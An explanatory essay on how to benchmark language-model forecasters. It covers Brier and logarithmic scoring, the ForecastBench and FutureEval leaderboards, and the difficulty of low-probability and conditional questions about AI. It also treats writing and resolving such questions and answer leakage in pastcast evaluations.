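# Benchmarks for language-model forecasting on AI topics, low-probability events and conditional questions

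## What the benchmark has to measure

A forecasting benchmark is a set of questions about the future, with rules for collecting probabilities on them and for scoring those probabilities once the outcomes are known. Researchers run such benchmarks on language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, often with supporting software. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes the usual forecasting product as a frontier model inside a scaffold, a program that guides the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start subagents.

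The human standard for language-model forecasters is the superforecaster, a person selected for a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several systems about level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, which asks about elections, prices, armed conflicts and sporting records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November after conversations with people at the institute, asks whether the systems can also forecast what happens if some condition is met, make truly causal forecasts, and predict the progress of AI itself. He assumes that accuracy will fall on less familiar kinds of question, and the open problem is how much. Accuracy also needs to be checked on events with a probability of a few percent or less,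 since many of the disasters that AI policy aims to prevent are that unlikely.

### Questions and scores

A forecasting question names an event, a date and a rule for deciding the answer. One ForecastBench question from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley on 28 October, according to Wikipedia. The rule and its named source, here Wikipedia, are the resolution criteria. Resolving the question means applying these criteria and recording a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it did not.

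Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so it is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not. Lower is better on both. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic score, which are useful baselines for a forecaster who knows nothing.

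Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes p and reports f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when f = p. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 100% gives 0.20. The expected logarithmic score is −p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f). Its slope in f is −p/f + (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is also zero only when f = p. With the same 80% belief, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.50, and reporting 95% worsens it to 0.64.

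The absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports f, the expected difference is p + f(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in f, so a forecaster who believes 80% does best by claiming 100%. The same article introduced the Brier Index, now ForecastBench's headline number, which is one minus the square root of the mean Brier score, written as a percentage. A mean Brier score of 0.086 becomes about 71%. The article first described the Index as proper too, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the absolute difference. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error and explained that the ranking of forecasters does not change. The Index is fine for display, but anyone who trains a model or pays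 a forecaster should use the underlying Brier score.

The two proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. The Brier penalty for a single forecast can't exceed 1, so if an event happens, the penalty is 0.90 for a forecast of 5% and only slightly higher, 0.998, for a forecast of 0.1%. The logarithmic penalties are 3.0 and 6.9, and the penalty for a forecast of exactly zero is infinite.

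A good average score mixes two abilities that a benchmark should report separately. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events given 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Take 100 questions, of which 40 resolve yes, and three forecasters:

- Anna says 40% every time. Her calibration is perfect and she has told nobody anything about any particular question. Her mean Brier score is 0.24.
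- Ben says 70% on 50 questions, of which 35 resolve yes, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 do. He is just as well calibrated as Anna, and he scores 0.15.
- Carla sorts the questions into the same two piles as Ben but says 95% and 1%. She discriminates exactly as well as he does and scores 0.185, because her numbers overstate what she knows.

When a forecaster uses a handful of distinct probabilities, the mean Brier score exactly equals a calibration error, minus a discrimination term, plus a constant that depends only on how often events happen in the set. For Carla that is 0.035 − 0.09 + 0.24. Separating calibration from discrimination matters because a developer can correct Carla's forecasts afterwards with a formula that pulls them towards the middle, but no such formula can give Anna the knowledge she lacks.

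### The two main live benchmarks

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models on events that have not yet happened, because newer models learn the answers to older, settled questions in training. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the version in use since October 2025, in which a new round of 500 questions appears every two weeks. Half are market questions from the prediction platforms Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data series: conflict events, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia tables. The two halves count equally in the final score, and every question has a yes-or-no answer.

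One leaderboard, Baseline, ranks models without tools or scaffolding. The other, Tournament, allows any enhancement and supplies the current market forecast. GPT-4.5 mostly copied these forecasts. Bastani and colleagues found that its answers on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the market figures in its prompt. Since models enter at different times and face different questions, the organisers adjust each Brier score for question difficulty. They estimate difficulty from the market's error on market questions. On dataset questions, they fit a statistical model that separates the difficulty of the question from the skill of the forecaster.

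FutureEval, which Metaculus (2026) launched in February, has three parts. For the model leaderboard, Metaculus runs each major model with one fixed prompt on most of its open questions and compares each pair of models by the difference in their logarithmic scores. If an event happens after one model gave it 80% and another gave it 60%, the first model scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29 higher. In the bot tournaments, outside developers enter their own scaffolded systems and compete for about $175,000 a year in prizes. The human baselines come from the platform's ordinary users and from a hand-picked group of Pro Forecasters, who answer around 100 questions per tournament. The organisers hide the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying (*FutureEval Spring Results*).

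FutureEval and ForecastBench differ enough that a model's standing on one may not carry over to the other. Metaculus's own review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, lists the main differences. People write FutureEval's questions by hand, and some are numeric or multiple-choice. FutureEval's standard bots see current news and combine five forecasts into one, while ForecastBench's baseline models do neither. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and the dataset type. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the point, but the point follows from the design, since a ten-year question asked in 2024 doesn't resolve until 2034.

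### Why AI, rare events and conditions need separate tests

Both benchmarks could in principle include all the questions that AI policy needs, and FutureEval already lists AI among its topics. But an overall average hides weakness on a small share of the questions. If one question in twenty concerns AI, and a model's Brier score is 0.10 worse on those questions, its overall score is only 0.005 worse. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models improve by about 0.016 a year, so about four months of progress at that rate would offset the difference.

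There is reason to expect such a defect, because forecasters start from the base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past), and the past few years of AI are a poor guide to the next one. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI every year. Alexander's example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year. One surprise at 5% is weak evidence, since events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 5% should happen about one time in twenty. A run of misses in the same direction would be much stronger evidence. Alexander reports that some experts dispute that there is a problem, and a benchmark could settle the dispute.

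The measures of AI progress also change. *AI and Its Consequences* includes a typical question, whether a frontier system will score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the end of August 2026, and gives a probability of 85%. The outcome depends partly on AI and partly on the test, which its maintainers may correct or its users may abandon before then. A question set on AI also has to cover more than test scores. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them by forecasting technical trends, but that politics, geopolitics and the economy now have more influence on what happens, and that forecasts in those areas have been worse. If Nardo is right, a model that extrapolates capability trends well has shown less than half of the forecasting ability a policymaker would want.

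Forecasts of rare events are hard to score. A question is low-probability if its reference forecast (the human median, market price or base rate that the model is compared with) is under 5% when the question is asked, whatever happens later. "Will a new pandemic begin in the next twelve months?" would qualify if the true yearly risk were 2%. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) uses that figure to show how long it can take to find out which forecasters are right. Such a pandemic would begin once in fifty years on average, and until one did, forecasters who said roughly 0% would have the better record. The chance of ten years in a row without one is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Even in expectation, the Brier penalty for saying 0% when the true probability is 2% is just 0.02² = 0.0004 per question. If twenty questions in a round of 500 were like this, the error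 would change the mean score by 0.000016, which is far too small to show up on a leaderboard.

But for some purposes, the difference between 2% and 0% is what matters. Metaculus advertises FutureEval as a guide to how far to trust an AI that calls a risk "improbable enough to ignore safely". A high overall rank is weak evidence that such a judgment can be trusted, because a model can achieve that rank almost entirely through questions with moderate probabilities.

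A conditional question asks for the probability of an outcome B if a condition A is met, written P(B|A). Alexander's example is the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, the forecast can't be scored because there is no outcome to compare it with. Prediction markets handle this by refunding the bets, which is one reason they have been slow to offer such questions. ForecastBench came close to testing conditional forecasting in its 2024 design. Half the questions were pairs, and models gave a probability for every combination of the two answers, which is enough to compute P(B|A) as P(A and B) divided by P(A). But Karger and colleagues didn't ask human forecasters about any of the pairs, to save money, and the current rounds contain only single questions.

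Competence on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse there. Cassi, a British start-up, had the leading system on the ForecastBench tournament board in July 2026. Alexander writes in *Open Thread 461* that Cassi responded to his agenda by saying it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already supplies them to institutional customers. That confidence may be justified, but buyers have no independent test to check it against.

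### Who would use the results

Alexander expects the first serious users to be funders and others in AI safety, who already take forecasts seriously, and politicians to be harder to persuade. A funder choosing between two research programmes wants to know how likely each is to matter if AI develops quickly and if it does not. A legislator wants to know the risk of some harm with and without a proposed rule. Comparing those two risks can mislead, because a legislature may pass the rule when danger is already rising, and then P(harm | rule) can exceed P(harm | no rule) even if the rule helps. Before each release, laboratories face a similar choice between safeguards whose value depends on events they hope will not happen.

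Decisions like these tend to raise conditional questions about improbable events involving AI. For example, if a leading laboratory publishes the weights of a model before the end of 2027, and its own safety policy places that model in the highest category of cyber risk, will an attack using the model cause more than $10 billion of damage within the following year? In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding informative questions with this structure. They asked experts to draw up simplified networks of events, in which each event's probability depends on the events before it, and tried the method on the debate over AI risk.

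Conditional questions about low-probability events compound the difficulties of both kinds. If each condition has a 20% chance of being met, and each outcome then has a 3% chance of happening, about 200 of a thousand such questions could be scored, and the event would happen in about six of those.

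## Writing questions about AI

Funders and legislators want forecasts about laws, spending and accidents as well as test scores, so a benchmark on AI should cover a wide range of AI topics. Copying questions from forecasting platforms won't achieve this. McCaslin and colleagues sorted 265 AI questions from such platforms by topic, and 48% of the labels they assigned were for AI capabilities and investment, but only 12% were for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and 7% for concrete harms.

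The simplest remedy is to set the number of questions for each topic before writing any. Here is one possible question for each of seven topics, with its main potential weakness.

| Topic | Sample question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Will ARC Prize report a score of at least 90% on the ARC-AGI-3 test, with its Standard harness, for any model by 30 June 2027? | The organisers may revise the test or the harness (the software through which a model takes it) |
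| Compute and spending | Will the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, show capital expenditure above $60 billion for the first quarter of 2027? | The figure includes spending unrelated to AI |
| Model releases | Will the Chinese developer DeepSeek publish downloadable weights for a model called V5 by 30 June 2027? | The company may pick another name |
| Research results | Will the *Annals of Mathematics* accept a paper in 2027 whose authors credit an AI system with the main proof? | Authors may divide the credit in a way that fits neither answer |
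| Incidents | Will the US cybersecurity agency CISA publish an advisory by 30 June 2027 that attributes an intrusion to an AI agent acting without instructions? | An incident may happen and never become public |
| Safety thresholds | Will OpenAI place a model in its highest category of biological risk by 31 December 2027, under the rules in force on 1 January 2027? | The company sets the threshold and also judges the model |
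| Laws | Will a US federal statute requiring AI developers to report safety incidents become law by 31 December 2027? | A narrow duty inside a larger bill may or may not count |

A writer can easily turn one quantity into several questions by asking about thresholds of $50, $60 and $70 billion, but the answers all depend on the same number, so they provide much less information than the answers to three independent questions would.

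### Choosing questions by how informative they are

A quota for each topic still leaves thousands of possible questions. The conditional trees of McCaslin and colleagues can help choose among them by how much each answer would change someone's mind about a larger issue, which they call the ultimate question. Theirs was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000.

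Between May 2022 and October 2023 the team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for a probability of extinction. The interviewee then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would greatly raise the probability of extinction. They picked the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming that event had happened. They repeated these steps for 2050 and 2070, or for earlier years if they expected AI to develop faster. Most experts have little practice in writing resolution criteria, so a separate team turned the interview notes into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters considered each question for about a minute. The researchers used these quick judgements to help choose a shortlist, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted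 question. Eleven experts answered random selections from the shortlist.

For each candidate question c, respondents gave the probability of a yes and the probability of the ultimate outcome U if the answer was yes. The probability of U after a no follows from these two numbers and the respondent's overall P(U). The value of information (VOI) is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

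where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. D(q, p) is how much a forecaster's expected logarithmic score improves by moving from p to q, if q is right. VOI is therefore the improvement a person expects on the ultimate question, U, from learning the answer to c. Someone who is already nearly certain about U can't gain much from any answer, so McCaslin and colleagues divide VOI by its maximum, the gain from learning the answer to U itself.

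Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a single AI incident will cause over $10 billion of damage before 2032. She can commission forecasts on one of three questions that resolve sooner.

| Candidate question | Chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no | VOI | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI incident cause over $100 million of damage by 2028? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.044 | 14% |
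| Will an AI agent black out a whole country for a day by 2028? | 1% | 80% | 9.3% | 0.014 | 4% |
| Will the best score on a certain coding test pass 95% by 2028? | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.0006 | 0.2% |

For the $100 million incident, the risk if the answer is no is (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.30)/0.80 = 5%. The divergences are D(0.30, 0.10) = 0.154 and D(0.05, 0.10) = 0.017, so the VOI is 0.20 × 0.154 + 0.80 × 0.017 = 0.044. The maximum possible VOI is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325. A national blackout would alarm the official far more, but it is so unlikely that she should expect to learn less from that question. Either answer to the coding score question is plausible, but neither would change her estimate much.

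McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The superforecasters rated nine of the 13 as more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.10). The most informative interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectively, scored 6.3% of the maximum for informativeness. The most informative platform question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%.

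That is a big gap, but the test was fairly easy to pass. Platform users favor questions that interest them, and nobody had selected the ten popular questions for what they would reveal about extinction. With eight respondents, one person's strong opinion could also move a question to the top, as happened with several of the highest-ranked questions. VOI also measures only how much people expect to change their minds, and we won't know whether they do until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

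Informativeness also differs between groups of forecasters. The experts rated a question about whether aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070 at nearly 15% of the maximum, while the superforecasters rated it at 0.37%. A benchmark's designers therefore have to decide whose uncertainty to reduce. The experts also found questions about 2050 and 2070 far more informative than questions about 2030 (5.9% of the maximum on average, against 0.63%), but the later questions resolve too late to be useful in a benchmark.

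For the purposes of a benchmark, I would add two cautions to the method itself.

The interviewers asked only for events that were at least 10% likely, and the question writers sometimes loosened a threshold to make a yes more likely. VOI also tends to be higher for events with a real chance of happening, as the blackout example shows. Ranking questions by VOI alone would leave a benchmark with few low-probability questions, so these need their own quota. A question can also be valuable to a policymaker but useless for ranking models if every competent forecaster gives it the same probability. A small trial with a few different models would identify such questions.

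### How AI questions break at resolution

Even an informative question may have no agreed answer when its resolution date arrives, often because a term that seemed clear turns out to be ambiguous. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere gives the example of how many floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) a dollar will buy. The question writer has to specify the numerical precision and whether a multiplication combined with an addition counts as one operation or two. The dollar amount is just as hard to define, and Sempere points to Inflection, a start-up that raised money from Nvidia and Microsoft and paid it back to them for chips and data centres.

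A question's wording can change forecasts by decades. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites the survey.

Even a careful definition can't be applied if nobody publishes the data it needs. Sempere defined a "leading lab" as one that had, in the previous two years, performed a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever, and warned that the necessary records might not exist in future. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the weights private, 19 had no estimate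 of training compute, including every one released in 2026. Sempere's definition would now be very hard to apply to the companies it was meant to capture.

Costa's audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from the current programme of METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by their time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Only seven systems had both a METR horizon and a compute estimate, which is very little data for a question about how the two are related. If METR changed its methods, a benchmark that relied on this record could lose the basis for most of its capability questions at once.

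METR has already changed its methods once in a way that affects question thresholds. Costa compared the logarithms of the horizons for the seven systems that METR measured under both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its test. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which a question writer could easily correct for. The fitted slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A forecaster who extrapolated the old trend would therefore aim too low. The exact slope is uncertain because it is based on only seven systems, and Costa picked the audit's 62 systems by hand. The audit measures gaps and breaks in the evidence and doesn't include an error rate for forecasting questions.

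A single version of a test can also produce two answers to the same question. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's flagship model on a test that puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Based on these scores, which ARC Prize published on the same day, "Will GPT-6 Astra score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3?" resolves no with the first harness and yes with the second.

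Naming an official source doesn't determine which harness's score counts, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either. Relying on the developer would favour a yes, since OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives 99.9%. News reports can also mix scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The same article reports that Astra with its reasoning effort set to none still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its result at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

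Question writers had some warning of this, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how much the harness had mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol five weeks before Astra's launch. A sound question specifies the harness, the reasoning effort and any limit on cost. A fixed harness suits comparisons between models, but a question about what users could soon do with a model should allow the best harness available.

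Maintainers also correct their tests. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and its top tier, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Reaching 90% took 45 correct answers before the correction and takes 39 now. OpenAI's launch announcement gives Astra 98% on Tier 4. That would be exactly 49 out of 50 on the old set, but on the corrected set it is presumably 42 out of 43, or 97.7%. The answer to a question with a 98% threshold would then depend on how the score is rounded, which the question's writer probably didn't consider. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top scores get too close to the maximum to show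 further progress. Any question that runs for more than a few months should specify what happens if the maintainers revise or retire the test.

Research results bring a different problem, because a claim can come years before its confirmation. The Millennium Problem forecast that Alexander criticised is an example. On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems. The company said it had a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can develop a singularity, a point at which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. It also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

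Anyone who resolved the question from that day's headlines would have said yes, because Quanta, a respected science magazine, ran an article titled *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, had not accepted it. Clay's rules require a two-year wait after publication before it can award a prize, so a question that relied on Clay's acceptance could not resolve yes in 2026 even if the proof is correct.

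Two further details could change the answer. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports OpenAI's statement that the proof establishes statements C and D in Clay's formulation, with a smooth external force acting on the fluid. Clay accepts a proof of any one of its four statements, but a question that paraphrased the problem as one about a fluid with no external force would have accidentally excluded this result. The word "AI" could also cause disagreement, because Quanta's headline credits AI and its summary credits mathematicians at OpenAI. According to International Business Times, around 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, after the company had tried smaller groups of agents on easier problems. The question writer has to settle in the resolution criteria how much of the credit belongs to the people who organised this work.

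### Rewriting a bad question

"Will AI solve a Millennium Problem in 2026?" leaves open what counts as a solution, how much people may help and whether the date applies to the announcement or the confirmation. Someone writing on 1 July 2026 could have asked instead:

> Between 1 July and 31 December 2026, will anyone publish an AI-produced solution to one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open on 1 July, which independent mathematicians confirm by 31 December 2027?

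The resolution criteria would then read:

- **Solution.** A complete proof of any statement that Clay's official problem description accepts as settling the problem. Clay need not award a prize.
- **AI-produced.** People may choose the problem, set up the system and edit the text, but may not supply a main idea of the proof. The panel decides this from the account published with the proof and any evidence against it.
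- **Confirmation.** At least two members of a panel of three mathematicians state in writing that the proof is correct. The benchmark names the panel before the question opens, and no member has ties to an AI developer. If a computer has checked the proof, the panel must still confirm that the formal statement matches Clay's.
- **Deadline.** If the panel is still examining a proof on 31 December 2027, the organisers annul the question. If no confirmed proof exists and none is under examination, it resolves no.

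OpenAI's announcement falls within the dates and, according to the company, meets the criteria for a solution and for AI production. The panel would have to decide whether it meets the remaining criteria. This version takes more work to resolve than the original and may take a year longer, but forecasters on both sides would accept the answer.

A benchmark that needs quicker answers can add narrower questions, such as whether a developer will publish a computer-checked proof by the end of 2026 (OpenAI says it already has) or whether Clay will award a prize by then (its rules prevent it). Sempere recommends bundles of overlapping questions for concepts that no single question captures, though they add to the cost and can be dull to forecast. A helpful exercise for any draft, used by the writers working with McCaslin and colleagues, is to invent cases in which the question would resolve yes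 without the intended event, or no despite it. The exercise should turn up cases such as two harnesses that give different scores or a proof that awaits confirmation.

### Letting machines write and resolve the questions

A benchmark needs hundreds of questions, and writing them this carefully takes time. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to both write and resolve the questions. Their system starts from seeds, which can be any pieces of text. They used 2,500, mostly news articles, along with notes on the expected revenue of large American companies. For each seed, an agent with web access proposes up to seven rough questions, and another agent adds resolution criteria. Other agents then rate each question for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an agent will be able to find the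 answer. The system keeps only questions with top marks on all three. In six days in the autumn of 2025 it produced 14,073 drafts, of which 1,499 remained after the ratings and the removal of duplicates.

After the questions closed at the end of the year, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 questions by hand and found four mistakes. The system had wrongly resolved one question as yes and another as no, and it had answered two of the three questions that the expert would have annulled.

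Bosse and colleagues assume beforehand that every error rate is equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. They estimate that 3.9% of questions (4/102) need annulling, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%, and that 4.9% of resolutions (5/102) are wrong, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The paper compares its 3.9% with the roughly 8% of questions that Metaculus has annulled over the years, and concludes that the machine matches or exceeds human quality. That conclusion seems too strong, because the interval includes 8% and the machine's questions ran for less than three months, while questions that stay open for years have more time to go wrong. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the machine's questions also judged them less favorably. They accepted 112 (the paper prints 122, which doesn't match its percentage or its total),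 called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12, or 8.1%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

An error rate of a few percent is tolerable when about 30% of questions resolve yes, as they did here, but it is a serious problem for rare events. If 1,000 questions cover events with a true probability of 2%, and a resolver wrongly records a yes for 1% of the events that did not happen, about 20 events will happen and about 10 more will be recorded by mistake. About a third of the recorded events will then be false. Catching these errors takes little work. The expert took 13 minutes on average to resolve a question by hand, so checking all 30 recorded events would take six and a half hours.

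Missed events are harder to find, because someone would have to spend about 210 hours checking the other 970 questions. Bosse and colleagues found that their agents struggled most with events that would not make the news. For example, the Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about additions to a US sanctions list, because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. Many AI incidents would be just as obscure.

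The reported error rates may not carry over to AI questions. Bosse and colleagues grouped their questions into twelve topics, none of them AI, and their checks did not cover the problems with harnesses and test versions described above. They suggest AI development as a topic for future work and call conditional questions perhaps the most promising extension. One of their published examples is already conditional, but its condition may be ambiguous. It asks whether at least three states will pay to keep national parks open "if a federal government shutdown occurs between October 15 and December 31, 2025". A shutdown began on 1 October that year and was still under way when the window opened. Unless the criteria specify whether an ongoing shutdown counts, nobody can tell if the condition was met.

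The existing studies don't show whether experts or machines write better questions about AI, because they measured different things. McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative their questions were, but couldn't report an annulment rate because the earliest questions resolve around 2030. Bosse and colleagues measured annulments and checked that stronger models score better on their questions, but didn't measure how much the answers would matter to anyone's decisions. Machine-written questions clearly cost less, but experts probably write more original ones. A member of McCaslin's team judged that existing platform questions fully or mostly covered only two of the 31 ideas about alignment from the interviews. A system that takes its ideas from the news would probably also miss many of the other 29.

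Questions based on experts' ideas can be hard to resolve, however. One interviewee's warning sign was the development of AI that plans and understands its strategic situation, as defined by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The best question the writers could come up with was whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such a system exists, with a panel of experts as a fallback.

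The two approaches work well together, because the machine accepts any text as a seed. A benchmark could feed it notes from expert interviews, have it draft several versions of each question and search for ambiguities, and leave the final choice to a person who knows the field. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to generate or filter questions to lower the cost of their method. But filtering too strictly at an early stage could discard good questions. A question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which they picked at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

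## Running the test so that models cannot already know the answers

Organisers can use the questions in two ways. In a live test, such as ForecastBench or FutureEval, models forecast events that have not happened yet, and organisers score the forecasts as the outcomes become known. In pastcasting, models forecast events that have already happened, and organisers withhold everything published after a chosen forecast date. Pastcasting is much faster but risks leakage, in which the answer, or a hint of it, reaches the model.

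FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, has described how the delay in live testing affects competitors. Its bot had answered a FutureEval question about norovirus in wastewater on 1 August 2026, and the company had to wait for the score. If it changed the bot's prompt in the meantime, it could not rerun the previous quarter with the old prompt for comparison. A pastcast gives scores the same day, and developers can repeat it with one change at a time. Each forecast should cost about the same to run in either kind of test, but for a pastcast with search, someone also has to build and check a controlled supply of old documents.

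Pastcasting can only use events from after the model's training, and this window is shrinking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers now release models sooner after training ends and replace them sooner. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with a training cutoff of June 2026 and a September release. In early October that leaves about three months of events, so a pastcast could not test how well this model forecasts a year ahead. Pastcasts are most useful for developing a system, and Paleka and colleagues recommend live tests for final claims about it.

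### How answers leak into a pastcast

A developer's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to which events a model has information about. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023. It replied that it knew of no such meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Instructions that developers add after training can also reveal later events. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

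The safest remedy is to use only events from after the model's release, but this excludes several months of questions. Wang, Wang and Deng took a looser approach with FABENCH, their set of 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Most of the models they tested came out after that date. They argue that none of these models had learned the answers in training, because the best score without search was only 55.0 on the Brier Index. But a model would also score 55.0 if it had learned 19% of the answers, gave those with certainty, and assigned a probability of 50% on every other question. The check therefore only rules out that a model had learned a large share of the answers.

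Search is a bigger source of leaks. Google and DuckDuckGo can limit results to pages from before a given date, but website owners often change a page without changing its date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page directly revealed the answer.

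One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search results included a missile database from 2017, to which its editors had since added launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. For a question about a war between the US and Iran by 2024, a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 revealed the answer because it listed no war. AI leaderboards pose the same problem as the missile database because their maintainers keep adding new scores to the same page.

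These leaks can make a weak forecaster seem accurate. El Lahib and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions, using different sets of pages. Its mean Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained the answer or strong hints of it. The researchers picked questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the effect on a typical question would be smaller.

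Search rankings can leak information about later events even if nobody has edited the pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", limited to results from before 2020, and found articles on US politics near the top, although the date became politically important only with the Capitol riot of 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to results from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. These examples don't prove that later events changed the rankings, but if they did, a filter that checks each page separately could not detect it.

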